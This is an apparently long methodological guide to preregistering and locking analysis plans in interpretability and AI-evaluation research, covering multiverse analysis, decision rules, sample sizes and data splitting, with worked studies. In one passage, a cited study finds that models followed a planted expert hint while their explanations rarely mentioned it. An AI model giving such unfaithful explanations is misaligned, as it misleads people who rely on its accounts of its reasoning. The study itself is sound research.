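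The small effect of the seed also depends on how coarse the claim is. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeated circuit discovery on 100 resampled versions of each dataset, for three models and three tasks. On average, two of the resulting circuits shared 56 percent of the edges found in either. New samples of prompts can therefore change many edges without changing a claim about layers and size. A researcher who wants to name individual edges should also report the overlap across resamples, because locking the seed would hide this variation. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an average overlap of 80 percent, over at least 100 resamples, as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

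Mahale's percentages come from one small model on one task and may not hold for others. A smaller grid for a second model, Pythia-160m, is preregistered but has not been run. The library lacks some defensible methods, and adding one that usually supports the most common claim would lower the flip rate. The missing methods therefore don't justify the preprint's description of the rate as a lower bound.

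### Four ways an explanation can fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which reports the random-BERT test, distinguishes four failure modes: estimation error, misspecification, a mismatch between measurement and claim, and non-identifiability. Locks help with some of these much more than others.

Estimation error covers results that vary with the seed, the dataset or the settings, and missing corrections for multiple comparisons. Locking choices helps most with this kind of error, because it stops the researcher from picking whichever setting gave the best result by chance. Reducing the variation itself still takes more data or repeated runs.

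Under misspecification, even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the model poorly. For example, a linear probe may be the wrong tool for something the model represents in a more complicated way. A lock can't improve the fit, but if the plan states a minimum fit, the researcher has to report if none reaches it instead of just presenting the best one.

A mismatch occurs when a researcher measures one thing but makes a claim about another, such as when she can read sentiment from a model's activations and concludes that the model has learned to compute it. The probe that beat chance on the random BERT could have led to this mistake. In a further test, the researchers trained probes on each layer of a trained BERT and of 100 randomised copies, using 1,000 sentences. The probes on every layer of the trained model beat chance by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than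 the probes on the randomised copies.

If the locked plan compares the probe's score on the real model with its scores on randomised copies, the researcher can't drop that comparison when the result is disappointing. The p-value is the number of copies that score at least as high as the real model, plus one, divided by the total number of copies plus one, so with 20 copies the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05. Locking a plan that compares the probe only with guessing preserves the mistake of leaving out the randomised copies.

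Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well, and locking choices in advance cannot fix this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. An input X is 0 or 1, two internal nodes A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. To test the circuit with only A, the researcher sets B to zero. The output still equals X, so the circuit perfectly matches the full model's output. The circuit with only B also matches it perfectly, as does the circuit with both nodes.

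She could preregister a rule such as "keep the smallest perfect circuit and break ties alphabetically", freeze A, and confirm it on any amount of held-out data. Nobody could accuse her of choosing A after the fact, but her evidence would support B just as well. More statements or seeds would not help, because the ambiguity is not due to chance.

She could instead force A to 1 while X is 0. The real system then outputs 1, but the circuit with only B ignores A and predicts 0, so she can rule it out. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both nodes. The plan should therefore include interventions for which the rival explanations predict different outputs, and she should report every explanation that the results don't rule out. In a large network, she may not know in advance which interventions would distinguish the explanations.

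The problem also occurs in trained networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked every candidate explanation in small networks and found many circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and several interpretations of a single circuit. Larger models may have a similar problem. In the 2025 study of resampled circuits, Méloux and colleagues also tried seven configurations on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with a task about comparing years. Six of the circuits had errors of 19 or 20 percent, but their overlap with a reference circuit ranged from 9 to 100 percent. The researchers caution that this instability is consistent with non-identifiability but doesn't prove it, because noise and approximation can also change a circuit.

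### One locked specification or many

Locking a choice takes one line in a plan, so researchers should lock every choice, including the seed. They still have to decide whether to lock a single specification or a set of them.

A researcher who preregisters a single specification can't search for a favourable one, and she gets one test with a known error rate. But her readers can't see how much the answer depends on her choices. If she preregistered one of Mahale's specifications, she might report an early-layer circuit while a colleague with an equally careful plan reported a late-layer one, and each paper would look sound on its own.

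The alternative is multiverse analysis, in which researchers run every defensible combination of choices and report all the results. Seeing the spread seems to help readers. Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Path Maps*, gave 48 participants data analyses by an AI agent. Participants who saw only one extreme result relied on it more than those who also saw alternatives, and they rarely thought of specific alternatives themselves. The same paper warns that researchers could use AI-made multiverses for p-hacking, by generating many results and keeping the one they want. A multiverse therefore needs locked rules of its own:

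- Which specifications belong. *IPMAN* (2026) recounts the case of a political science study with 3.6 billion specifications, which a critic accused of overstating uncertainty because many of them were poorly justified. Each option needs a reason, and Mahale's requirement of a published implementation is one way to supply it.
- Whether they all measure the same quantity. If not, as *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) points out, the results may differ because the questions do. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) for this reason reports its linear and logistic regressions in separate multiverses.
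- How to treat failures. *Making Uncertainty Visible* marks failed specifications in its charts. Without a rule for them, a researcher can drop an inconvenient part of the grid as a technical problem.
- What result would count for or against the claim. Mahale set a minimum share for the commonest claim and computed no p-value across specifications, because they form a designed grid and not a random sample.
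- Which breakdowns to publish. The comparison with random circuits reversed once size was fixed, so the plan should name any outcome, such as size, that could distort a pooled figure.

Software can run a multiverse once the researcher has listed the choices. Boba turns an annotated script into every combination of its options, and Milliways helps readers trace which decisions produce a pattern of results. Making sure the list is complete is harder. ForkSCOPE, built by Balaji and colleagues, starts without a list and uses language models to extract the choices from the code of finished analyses. From 223 analyses of the red-card question, 204 by AI agents and 19 by human teams, it recovered 317 decisions with a total of 777 options. Only 17 decisions were both common and seriously contested. Between 7 and 9 percent of the choices appeared in the code but not in the written report, so someone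 who builds a list from published methods sections will miss some.

ForkSCOPE's viewer shows which decisions account for variation in the results but hides the direction in which each option moves them, so that researchers can choose options on their merits. Mapping the 223 analyses cost $804 in model calls, and ten repeated runs of the tool's last grouping step gave between about 281 and 317 decisions. The common decisions were stable, and all 40 that more than ten analyses had reached reappeared in an independent second run. Balaji and colleagues have tried the tool on one social science question, not on interpretability work.

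A single specification is better when the claim concerns one particular procedure. If a company will monitor its model with the probe at layer 23, using a fixed threshold and fixed preprocessing, the researcher should test exactly that procedure, because the performance of other probes is irrelevant. A single specification is also better when each run takes a lot of compute, or when only one option has a clear justification. A multiverse is better when several specifications are equally defensible and the claim is about the model itself, such as "this behaviour depends mainly on early layers", because such a claim should hold under a different metric or ablation.

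She can also combine them. In the forty-layer study, she could vary the metric, the ablation and the wording on the discovery data to learn which choices affect the result most. Before running anything on held-out data, she would lock one specification as the primary outcome and a small grid over those choices as a secondary outcome. If the primary test succeeds but most of the grid gives a different result, she can claim an effect under the specification she locked, but not a general fact about where the model represents truth.

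## Writing the analysis plan

The researcher locks her specification in the analysis plan. The plan is detailed enough if a colleague who has never spoken to her could use it to run the study and reach the same verdict from the same data.

### What each field has to settle

The analysis plan should start with a claim that one experiment can test. "The model represents truth at layer 23" is too broad. The claim should name the model, the intervention and the comparison: "in this model, moving the activations at the selected layer along the probe's direction switches true-or-false answers more often than moving them equally far in a random direction." The comparison with a random direction is needed because any large enough change to the activations will disturb some answers. The plan should also state why the researcher wants to know, since the purpose determines how large an effect has to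 be to matter.

A model's name is rarely enough to identify it. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) proposes a template in which researchers record the exact version, the access date if they reach the model through a company's interface, and the checkpoint hash (a fingerprint of the weights file) and any compression if they run it themselves. If they plan to confirm the result on a model that doesn't exist yet, they need to give a rule for choosing it instead. The plan should include the same details for every other model the study uses. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) used language-model sessions to extract claims from published sources but did not log the model's identity or the prompts, so readers can't repeat the extraction, though they can check the extracted entries against the sources.

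The plan includes each prompt word for word, along with the format in which the model must answer. In *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning*, Gan, Wei and colleagues (2026) changed only the answer format, for instance from plain text to a JSON field, on a model they had not yet fine-tuned. Its accuracy changed by 22.5 points on average across six tasks, and by up to 70 points on one. The plan also records the sampling settings, including the temperature (how random the output is), the seeds, the number of retries and the maximum length of an answer. When Gan and colleagues corrected a single length limit, the measured effect of fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, went from a modest gain to a large loss.

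The scorer, which turns outputs into results, can matter as much as the model. Singh changed only the filter that extracts final answers, and one small model's GSM8K accuracy rose from 23.2 to 56.6 percent on the same outputs. If another language model does the scoring, the plan needs that model's version and prompt, and a rule for when it refuses or when two judges disagree.

Some outputs will be refusals or nonsense. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and refuses 20. Its accuracy is 87.5 percent if the researcher drops the refusals and 70 percent if she counts them as errors. In her own study, altering the activations may also damage the model so badly that it stops giving sensible answers. If she counts every different output as a changed answer, the damage will look like support for her claim.

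The researcher excludes only items, not outputs, and ideally makes all exclusions before running any test. For example, she might remove duplicate statements. She also names one primary outcome, lists the secondary ones, and states how she will correct for multiple comparisons.

The researcher should also record what she tried before writing the plan. Vaccaro asks how many prompts she explored, which models she tested, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. A reader needs to know if she tried fifteen prompts and registered the one that gave the expected pattern.

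### Two templates

Vaccaro's template is for behavioural experiments that put AI agents through economic games, moral dilemmas and similar tasks. The other candidate is *PREP-Eval*, a protocol by Carro, Burnell and colleagues for AI evaluations in general. They modelled it on a widely used procedure for data-mining projects and designed it particularly for small and medium-sized teams. Its six phases are goals, evaluation design, project plan, data collection, analysis, and conclusions. The researcher registers the plan at the end of the third phase and a final report, with any deviations from the plan, at the end of the sixth.

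| | PREP-Eval | Vaccaro's template |
|---|---|---|
| Main entries | Purpose, technical objectives, success criteria, methods and reasons for choosing them, analysis, resources, timeline | Exact models and settings, full prompts, pilot history, primary outcome, test, decision rule, exclusions |
| Later stages | The team may return to an earlier phase or start a new cycle | The researcher writes the rules for later stages in advance |
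| Changes to the plan | Allowed if explained, including changes to the analysis after a first look at the data | Allowed if disclosed and justified |
| Who sees the plan | Private or public | Public registry recommended |
| Use shown in the paper | Five existing studies recast in its format, and one hypothetical case | None |

PREP-Eval is better for organising a project, but Vaccaro's template is better for removing forking paths from the analysis. The difference matters most at the start of the analysis phase, when PREP-Eval tells evaluators to explore the data, look for unexpected patterns and adjust the analysis plan. It requires them to record the change, but the adjusted analysis is still not confirmatory, so in a staged evaluation, evaluators should do this step on the discovery data.

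Vaccaro's description of her template doesn't mention a sample-size calculation or a third result between success and failure, so researchers who use the template should check that their plans include both. The template's fields cover prompts and outputs, so researchers who alter activations need to add fields for details such as how they number the layers, which word they read the activations at, and how far they move the activations.

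Neither paper reports a study that was planned with its template from the start. Carro and colleagues filled in theirs from published papers, which shows that the template can describe an evaluation but not that it improves one. They also advise against using it for purely exploratory work, for routine evaluations with settled methods, or under very short deadlines. Vaccaro simulated the problem by testing, under 2,430 specifications, whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an arbitrary number pull an estimate towards it. The results ranged from the reverse of the human effect to an effect well above the usual human strength. Like Mahale's circuit study, this shows that results depend on the specification, but not whether researchers who fill in the template lock the choices that matter.

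### Rules with three results

A decision rule states in numbers which results will count for the claim and which will count against it. Results that satisfy neither condition are inconclusive. Without this third category, readers can mistake the results of a study that was too small to detect an effect for evidence that there is no effect.

Singh's study of compressed models is a clear example. Developers compress a language model by storing its weights with fewer bits. Two popular methods, GPTQ and AWQ, use a sample of ordinary text to decide how. Singh asked whether a different random sample was enough to change which method scored higher. The experiment had eight cells (four models, each on two benchmarks), with five random samples per cell. In each cell, Singh recorded whether the winner changed between samples. Singh also compared the gap between the methods' average scores with the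 spread, which is how far a method's score moved across the five samples (taking the larger of the two methods' figures).

| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Supported | The winner changes in at least 3 of 8 cells, or the spread is at least as large as the gap in at least 4 |
| Disconfirmed | The winner changes in at most 1 of 8 cells, and the spread is less than half the gap in at least 6 |
| Inconclusive | All eight cells are complete and neither condition holds |
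| Undecided | Some of the eight cells are missing |

The winner changed in five cells and the spread matched or exceeded the gap in seven, so the rule returned "supported". The conditions for "supported" and "disconfirmed" cannot both hold, and this is worth checking before locking any such rule.

The last row mattered because the experiment ran in two stages. The first stage covered four cells on the smaller models, and a separate rule, also frozen beforehand, determined whether to build the other four. If the study stopped after the first stage, the plan required Singh to describe the four results and leave the hypothesis undecided. The winner changed in two of those cells, and the spread matched or exceeded the gap in three. Without that requirement, a researcher could have halved both thresholds to two cells and claimed support for the hypothesis after the first stage.

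A clearly stated threshold can still be too easy to meet. If two methods are equally good and each sample picks the winner at random, all five samples agree only one time in sixteen, so the winner will change in about 94 percent of cells. Requiring a change in three of eight cells is therefore a low bar for closely matched methods. Singh also found afterwards that the 1,000 GSM8K items were too few to measure the gap properly in three of the four GSM8K cells. The verdict doesn't depend on those three, because all four cells on MMLU, a much larger multiple-choice test, met the spread condition. Before locking a rule, a researcher should simulate how often it would return "supported" if her claim were false.

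Some bars are impossible to fail. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, a preprint on reverse-engineering a tiny transformer, McCann (2026) set four numerical bars before the analysis. On the main model, the explanation missed the first bar because its predictions differed from the model's outputs by 1.74 times the allowed amount. It was certain to pass the second because McCann had derived the explanation from the model's own weights.

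The other two bars required a correlation above 0.99 between the predicted and measured effects of interfering with a component. The planned prediction method gave correlations between −0.63 and 0.59 across five training runs, so McCann replaced it with one that is mathematically equal to the measurement, apart from rounding. The threshold stayed at 0.99, but passing it no longer showed anything. McCann acknowledges this and treats a comparison between separately trained models, where the bars could be missed and were, as the real test. A plan therefore has to fix how the score is calculated as well as the threshold.

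When a plan sets a threshold that the results could miss, readers can hold the researchers to it. Gan and colleagues preregistered a margin of 0.10 for a score meant to detect corrupted training data. They report that the score fell short of this margin on two of three models for the hardest kind of corruption.

### How many items the rule needs

Power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If a plan allows two definite verdicts and an inconclusive one, the study needs enough items to be able to reach either definite verdict, so the researcher has to calculate the power for each.

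Singh gives a formula for showing that two models are equally accurate to within a margin m. Both models answer the same items, and p is the share of items that exactly one of them gets right. The number of items needed is

n = p × ((1.645 + 0.842) / m)²,

where 1.645 corresponds to a 5 percent error rate and 0.842 to 80 percent power, assuming that the models are in fact equally good. For a typical compressed model on MMLU, p is 0.14, so a margin of 2 points requires 2,164 items. A margin of 1 point requires four times as many. A difficult benchmark doesn't necessarily need more items, because only the rate of disagreement matters. If the researcher has fewer items than this and finds no significant difference, she can report the difference and its interval, but she can't call the models equivalent.

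For the forty-layer study, suppose she considers an effect of less than 5 percentage points too small to matter. Her primary outcome is the share of answers that switch when she moves the activations along the probe's direction, minus the share that switch with a random direction. She calls the claim supported if the whole 95 percent interval for this difference lies above 5 points, not supported if it all lies below 5, and inconclusive otherwise. In her pilot, exactly one of the two alterations switched the answer for 25 percent of statements. Because her rule uses a two-sided 95 percent interval, 1.96 replaces 1.645:

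n = 0.25 × ((1.96 + 0.842) / 0.05)² ≈ 785.

With 800 held-out statements, she has about an 81 percent chance of returning "not supported" if the true difference is zero, and about an 82 percent chance of returning "supported" if it is 10 points. With 200 statements, both chances would be around 30 percent, so her result would probably be inconclusive. Even with 800, if the true difference were exactly 5 points, her result would be inconclusive 95 percent of the time.

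The plan should include the formula or the code, because it is easy to use the wrong formula. Singh notes that the project's existing software used a critical value of 1.96 instead of the 1.645 needed for the equivalence test, which would have raised every required sample size by about 27 percent with no visible sign of a mistake.

### A selection rule that two people would apply alike

If a draft plan says only "We will study the most promising layers," readers could follow it and still choose different layers. Suppose that, out of 400 validation statements, the probes at layers 23 and 24 each classify 284 correctly, layer 25 gets 281 and layer 9 gets 279. One reader might take layer 23, another might take every layer with more than 280 correct, and a third might choose layer 24 because the layers on both sides of it also score well. A fourth might take layers 23 and 9 to cover different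 parts of the model.

This version leaves no such choice:

1. Number the layers from 1 to 40 in processing order. Read the activations at the end of each layer, at the last word-piece of the statement.
2. Score each probe by how many of the 400 validation statements it classifies correctly. Do not convert the counts to rounded percentages.
3. A layer qualifies if its probe gets at least 240 right.
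4. Select the qualifying layer with the highest count. In a tie, select the one with the lowest number.
5. If a run crashes, repeat it once with the same seed. If it crashes again, that layer does not qualify.
6. If no layer qualifies, do not run stage two. Publish all forty counts and report that the main claim remains untested.

With the scores above, everyone selects layer 23. The bar of 240, or 60 percent, allows for the size of the search. If the forty probes' answers were all independent random guesses, the best probe would reach 240 only about 0.2 percent of the time. Without step 6, a researcher whose best layer scored 236 might decide that was close enough.

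Rules can also adjust the design of a later stage. In Vaccaro's example, the researchers add 500 tokens of context if accuracy in the pilot is below 20 percent, and switch to a reserve set of harder items if it is above 90 percent.

Even a careful plan can contain an ambiguous phrase. In another part of the compressed-model study, Singh audited published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and counted how many rested on too few test items. The frozen plan set a margin of 2 points and added "and at the claim's own margin when it states one". None of the sources stated a margin. Singh first used 2 points and found 1 undersized evaluation among 12. Singh then reread the phrase, treated the largest difference each source had reported as its margin, and found 5. A separate ruling reduced this to 4, which was the published figure for ten days until Singh withdrew the second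 reading. The final count was 1 of 11. A sentence in the plan saying what to do when a source states no margin would have prevented these revisions.

A researcher can catch many such gaps by inventing a few tables of scores, including one with a tie and one where nothing qualifies, and asking two colleagues to apply the rule separately. If they disagree, she rewrites the rule. She can also write the rule as a short program and attach it to the plan.

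### A plan for the forty-layer study

This short plan uses the selection rule and the sample size worked out above. The pilot history is invented, like the rest of the example.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Moving the activations at the selected layer along the probe's direction switches true-or-false answers more often than moving them equally far in a random direction |
| Model | Name, version and checkpoint hash; no compression |
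| Prompt and settings | Attached prompt, word for word; temperature 0; at most 5 tokens; no retries |
| Data | 400 statements to train the probes, 400 to select the layer, 800 held out |
| Exclusions | Exact duplicates, before the split; none afterwards |
| Selection rule | Steps 1 to 6 above |
| Alteration | Push the activations towards the opposite answer by half their average length on the validation statements. For comparison, push them equally far in a random direction, drawn afresh for each statement with seed 1 |
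| Scorer | Attached script: the first word must be "true" or "false"; anything else is invalid |
| Invalid outputs | Count as no switch. If more than 10 percent are invalid under either alteration, the result is inconclusive |
| Primary outcome | Share of the 800 answers that switch with the probe's direction, minus the share that switch with the random direction |
| Test and decision | 95 percent interval for the paired difference. Supported: all above 5 points. Not supported: all below 5 points. Otherwise inconclusive |
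| Secondary outcomes | The same difference on six other tasks, with a Bonferroni correction; a grid of 12 specifications (three wordings, two alteration strengths, two scoring scripts), all reported. Neither can rescue the main claim |
| Incomplete run | If the 800 statements cannot all be run, the claim is undecided |
| Pilot history | Nine prompts and two models, tried on 100 other statements; results attached |
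| Exploratory | Everything not listed here |

The researcher can complete every entry before stage one. Freezing the selection then adds only the layer's number and the trained probe.

### What to leave open

The plan doesn't have to cover every analysis. After the researcher has saved the primary result, she can examine the held-out statements however she likes. She might ask which kinds of statement the alteration affected least, or whether layer 25 would have worked better. She reports this work separately, labels it exploratory and says roughly how many analyses she tried.

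Unplanned findings can be among the most useful. McCann would not have discovered that the standard way of predicting a component's effect can fail on fully trained networks if the planned method had not missed its bar so clearly. If the forty-layer study suggests that the alteration works only on statements about geography, the researcher can write a new plan with that as its primary claim.

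## Dividing the data and freezing the selection

The plan for the forty-layer study assigns 400 statements to training the probes, 400 to selecting the layer and 800 to the held-out test. The researcher still has to decide which statements go where, and how to pass the selected layer to stage two so that she can't change it later. She works in this order:

1. Divide the data by a rule that doesn't depend on any result.
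2. Make every choice on the discovery data.
3. Write the choices to a file that the test script reads.
4. Freeze the file.
5. Run the held-out test once and report whatever it returns.

Researchers have to divide the data before they make a selection, because a later split can't undo a choice that already used all the data. Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed this by replacing brain scans with random numbers.

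### Rules for dividing the data

A random draw with a recorded seed is usually good enough, but a researcher could draw several splits and keep the one that suits her. A hash function leaves less room for this. It turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. If she hashes each statement's identifier, she can send the statements whose numbers end in 00 to 24 to training, 25 to 49 to selection and 50 to 99 to the held-out test. Anyone with the identifiers can repeat the division, and she can add statements later without moving the others. The portions will only roughly match the planned sizes. If she needs exactly 800 held-out statements, she can sort the list by hash and cut it to the planned sizes, but later additions may push some statements across a boundary.

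*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) used a hash to divide 2,116 multiple-choice questions. The preprint examines whether a language model that explains an answer reuses the computation that produced it or makes up a plausible story afterwards. Before each question, the model read a sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This raised the share of answers naming that option by 64 to 68 percentage points in the three main models, although their explanations rarely mentioned the expert.

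The hash assigned each question to a development, selection or held-out test portion. Eftekharizadeh built the methods on the development portion, used the selection portion to settle remaining choices, such as where in the network to intervene, and analysed each test portion once. Using separate questions for selection keeps a method from gaining an advantage at that stage just because it happens to fit the development questions. The test's statistical power depended on the minority of questions on which the model resisted the expert's suggestion, so a study like this needs a large test portion.

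Related items need to stay in the same portion of the data, so Ma and colleagues kept all continuations of an opening text together. *Have I Seen Enough?* held out whole videos, and when two questions were paired with two clips from the same video, it kept all four combinations in one portion. In the forty-layer study, "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is the capital of Italy" belong together, so the researcher should hash an identifier for the pair instead of one for each statement.

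The rule for dividing the data also determines what a successful test can show. Random or hashed portions contain the same kinds of statement, so success on the held-out portion shows that the finding wasn't luck with particular statements, but not that the probe works on a different kind. Testing that requires holding out a whole kind. The video study also did this, by training a probe on all but one family of benchmarks and applying it unchanged to the remaining one.

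### Which results could influence which choices

The designer of a selection rule may have seen the test data even if the rule never uses them. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, kept track of this in a study of how to choose training settings, such as the learning rate, for image classifiers. Each classifier had to work on a domain, such as a style of image or a camera location, that was absent from its training data. The usual method picks the settings that do best on held-out images from the training domains. Zaveri asked whether it helps to leave out one training domain at a time and see how well the settings do there, since this is more like the real task.

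Here the target results are the scores on the absent domains. In the first stage, Zaveri compared the two approaches on the image benchmark PACS and a set of product reviews, and found no consistent gain. In the second, Zaveri obtained target results for all 64 candidate settings on each of eight tasks from two more benchmarks, VLCS and Office-Home, and used them to design one new rule. The rule keeps the 16 settings that do best by the usual method, then picks the one with the highest average score on left-out domains after subtracting a penalty for variation between domains. Zaveri then froze the rule and tested it on two untouched benchmarks, TerraIncognita and SVIRO.

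The table below rearranges Zaveri's own chronology to show which results could have influenced which choices.

| Results | Design of the frozen rule | Settings picked in the confirmation tasks | Later comparison of ten rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target results on PACS and reviews | Yes | Only through the rule | Yes |
| Target results on VLCS and Office-Home | Yes | Only through the rule | Yes |
| Training-domain scores on TerraIncognita and SVIRO | No | Yes | Yes |
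| Target results on TerraIncognita and SVIRO | No | No | Yes |

The last row shows that the target results on TerraIncognita and SVIRO can test the frozen rule, because they influenced neither its design nor the settings it picked. Zaveri later compared ten rules, including the usual method and the frozen rule, but the same results can't confirm any of the eight new ones.

The frozen rule beat the usual method by 0.097 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.685 to 0.960, and it did better on only 5 of the 14 tasks. The settings it picked scored better than the usual choice on the left-out training domains in all 14 tasks, but this is not evidence about the target domains, because the usual choice was always on the shortlist and the rule could not have picked settings that scored worse.

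The results also suggested limiting the rule to the eight settings that the usual method ranked highest. When the rule picked settings ranked second to eighth, it won five tasks and lost three, but when it picked settings ranked ninth to sixteenth, it lost all six. Because this shortlist would be based on the target results from TerraIncognita and SVIRO, Zaveri points out that the new rule would need fresh data. It would also pick different settings on some tasks, so the wins and losses above don't estimate how well it would do.

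To make a table like this, a researcher gives each set of results a row and each choice a column. She writes "yes" wherever the person who made the choice had seen the results or could have seen them, even if she thinks they had no effect on the choice. In the forty-layer study, the pilot could have influenced the prompt and the sample size, and the validation statements determine the layer and the size of the push. The row for the 800 held-out statements should contain "no" in every column. A "yes" in any column means those statements are discovery data for that choice. She should also include rows for results that are easy to overlook, such as published scores on the same benchmark or her own earlier results on another model.

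### What to put in the frozen file

For the forty-layer study, the file contains the number of the selected layer, the trained probe, the direction and size of the push, the scoring script and the identifiers of the held-out statements. The test script should read all of these from the file, so that the researcher can't change a setting when she types the command. Before freezing it, she should run the whole script on discovery data to find bugs.

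The file should also include the controls. In *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, Li and Li (2026) studied models that must decide whether to call a tool, ask for clarification, answer directly or decline. When their method detects that a model is likely to make a particular kind of mistake, it pushes the activations towards the right decision. They used 2,556 cases for training, 548 for validation and 548 for testing. For three of the seven models, they fixed the direction, the detection threshold and the strength of the push before opening the test cases.

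They also fixed 59 random directions of equal strength, so that they could not later replace any that worked too well. In each of the three models, the chosen direction outperformed all 59, which gives a p-value of 1/60, or about 0.017.

Their plan also set rules for when to stop and when to withhold a claim. They dropped one benchmark before any intervention because it had too few errors of the required kinds and agreement between paraphrases was 0.56, below the required 0.80. On the test cases, a claim of successful repair had to meet ten conditions. Of the decisions that moved away from the targeted mistake, 58 percent in one model and 63 percent in another changed to the right action, but the uncertainty was too large to claim a successful repair under the plan's rules.

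When an intervention fails on the test cases, a researcher will be tempted to increase its strength. Eftekharizadeh's plan ruled this out in advance, because increasing the strength until the model's text changes would be a search over strengths. The plan also prohibited replacing a method that had failed on the test cases with a new one.

### A worked case: sign errors in mathematics

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) tests whether finding where a network makes a decision also shows researchers where they can change it. The preprint follows the whole procedure in unusual detail, so readers can check where it did and didn't hold.

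They studied mistakes that consist of a single wrong sign. When asked for the determinant of a 4×4 matrix, which is calculated by adding and subtracting products in a fixed pattern, the model Qwen-2.5-72B answered 323 instead of 83. Every calculation was right, but it had written one minus where the pattern requires a plus. The other task was integration by parts, a calculus technique that introduces a new minus sign with each use.

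The researchers replayed each solution up to the word-piece before the sign. At every layer, they measured the lead, i.e. the model's score for the sign it went on to write minus its score for the other sign. In most cases the lead was largest in the last quarter of the network. They then tried to change the sign with this edit:

h ← h − α(h · d̂)d̂

Here h is the output of a layer, d̂ is a unit vector along which the score for minus rises and the score for plus falls, and α is the dose. At a dose of 1, the edit removes the part of h along d̂. At a dose of 3, it reverses that part and doubles its size. The researchers applied the edit at two late layers and counted a flip if the lead fell below zero. A random push of the same size flipped 1 of 923 cases.

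The researchers had 1,000 discovery cases and 2,253 held-out cases from five models, including both sign errors and correct solutions. The two sets came from separate batches of problems rather than a random split of one pool. Such batches can overlap, so they compared the matrices as well as their identifiers and removed duplicates. This removed 59 of Qwen's 206 determinant-error cases. They allowed themselves to restart a held-out run after a technical crash, but not because they disliked the result.

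They froze six plans, one for each model and a separate one for Llama on integration. Each freeze contained the following:

- The plan, with the division of the data, the layers, the method for computing the direction, the predictions and numerical pass marks.
- The held-out cases themselves, so that nobody could add or remove any later.
- The files that name the layers, copied unchanged from the discovery stage.

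The plan listed six predictions for each model: the sign is decided late, the frozen layers push towards the written sign, the direction separates minus from plus cases, removing the direction weakens errors, the sign signal affects correct answers in a stated way, and the edit flips errors while a random push doesn't. For Phi-4, the prediction was instead that the interventions would have almost no effect.

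On the held-out cases, a dose of 3 flipped between 24 and 93 percent (13 of 14) of the wrong minus signs in four models, depending on the task. In Phi-4 it flipped only about 4 percent on both tasks, although Phi-4's decisions were the most consistently late. This result is the basis for the paper's title. The edit also broke 74 of 76 correct minus signs in Llama's held-out determinants, so it removes minus signs in general, not just wrong ones.

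| Model | Plan frozen | Checks passed | What missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 31 August | 6 of 6 | Nothing |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 31 August | 5 of 6 | At the frozen layers, the direction separated plus and minus cases the wrong way round |
| Gemma-3-27B | 13 September | 1 of 5 | Late decisions, the push from one layer, the separation of plus and minus cases, and the effect of removing the direction |
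| Mistral-Small-24B | 14 September | 5 of 6 | 55.7 percent of integration errors peaked late, against a pass mark of 60 |
| Phi-4-14B | 15 September | 6 of 6 | Nothing |

That makes 23 of 29, because the researchers withdrew one of Gemma's pass marks before measuring anything. Most of the misses were narrow. For example, removing the direction from Gemma reduced the lead by 1.24 points, but the plan required 1.5. In Qwen, the predicted separation appeared one layer late, at layer 79, and Agarwal and colleagues counted that as a miss.

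The total includes one check that the researchers label exploratory, because no steering file for Llama existed when they froze its plan. Without that check, the count is 22 of 28. The checks also differ between models. Both models passed the prediction about correct answers, but Mistral's plan required the edit to break at least 40 percent of them (it broke 79 of 107), while Llama's plan allowed inserting average activations from error cases to break at most 5 percent (it broke none of 130). The total therefore measures how well the researchers forecast each model's results, not how often one general law held.

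Some of the pass marks overlap. Under Gemma's plan, flipping at least 5 percent of errors was evidence that the edit works, while under Phi's, flipping up to 10 percent was evidence that it doesn't. A rate of 7 percent would have met both. The actual rates, 27 percent for Gemma and 4 percent for Phi, were outside the overlap.

### How well its protections held

The researchers worked through the models in sequence and used what they learned from earlier ones to set the pass marks for later ones. When they froze Gemma's plan on 13 September, the last of Qwen's held-out results had been in their repository for eight days. They call this a replication design and argue that it leaks nothing, because they froze each model's plan before they had any held-out results for that model.

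This is right for each model alone, since Qwen's results contain none of Gemma's cases. But the 29 checks aren't 29 tests of a theory that the researchers fixed at the start. For any general claim about language models, Llama and Qwen served partly as development data. The three later models are a better test of such a claim, and they passed 12 of 17 checks, compared with 11 of 12 for the first two. This lower pass rate gives no sign that the lessons made the later pass marks too easy. However, Gemma accounts for most of the difference, and five models are too few to settle the question.

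The forecast for Phi needs a similar qualification. The researchers chose the pass marks using discovery data, so they were predicting that a pattern would repeat in new cases of the same model. They had not derived Phi's resistance from a theory before looking at Phi. A researcher testing several models can avoid the problem by freezing all plans before the first held-out run. Otherwise, she should add what she learned from each model to her table of influences.

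Many of the preprint's tables combine discovery and held-out cases. The researchers pooled them because single groups of cases are small and because they had frozen the direction and the layers before scoring the held-out batch. Pooling still keeps part of any inflation from selection, but the flip rates seem to contain little of it. The researchers ran the edit on both batches in nine of the ten combinations of model and task, and the held-out flip rate was higher in six of those nine. Low inflation is plausible because they computed the direction from the model's weights and chose the layers by their contribution to the lead, not by the number of flips.

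Pooling matters more when the batches disagree, as they do for Gemma's correct answers:

| Gemma, dose of 3 | Discovery | Held out | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determinants: wrong minus signs flipped | 16 of 43 (37%) | 17 of 41 (41%) | 33 of 84 (39%) |
| Determinants: correct minus signs broken | 4 of 33 (12%) | 70 of 93 (75%) | 74 of 126 (59%) |
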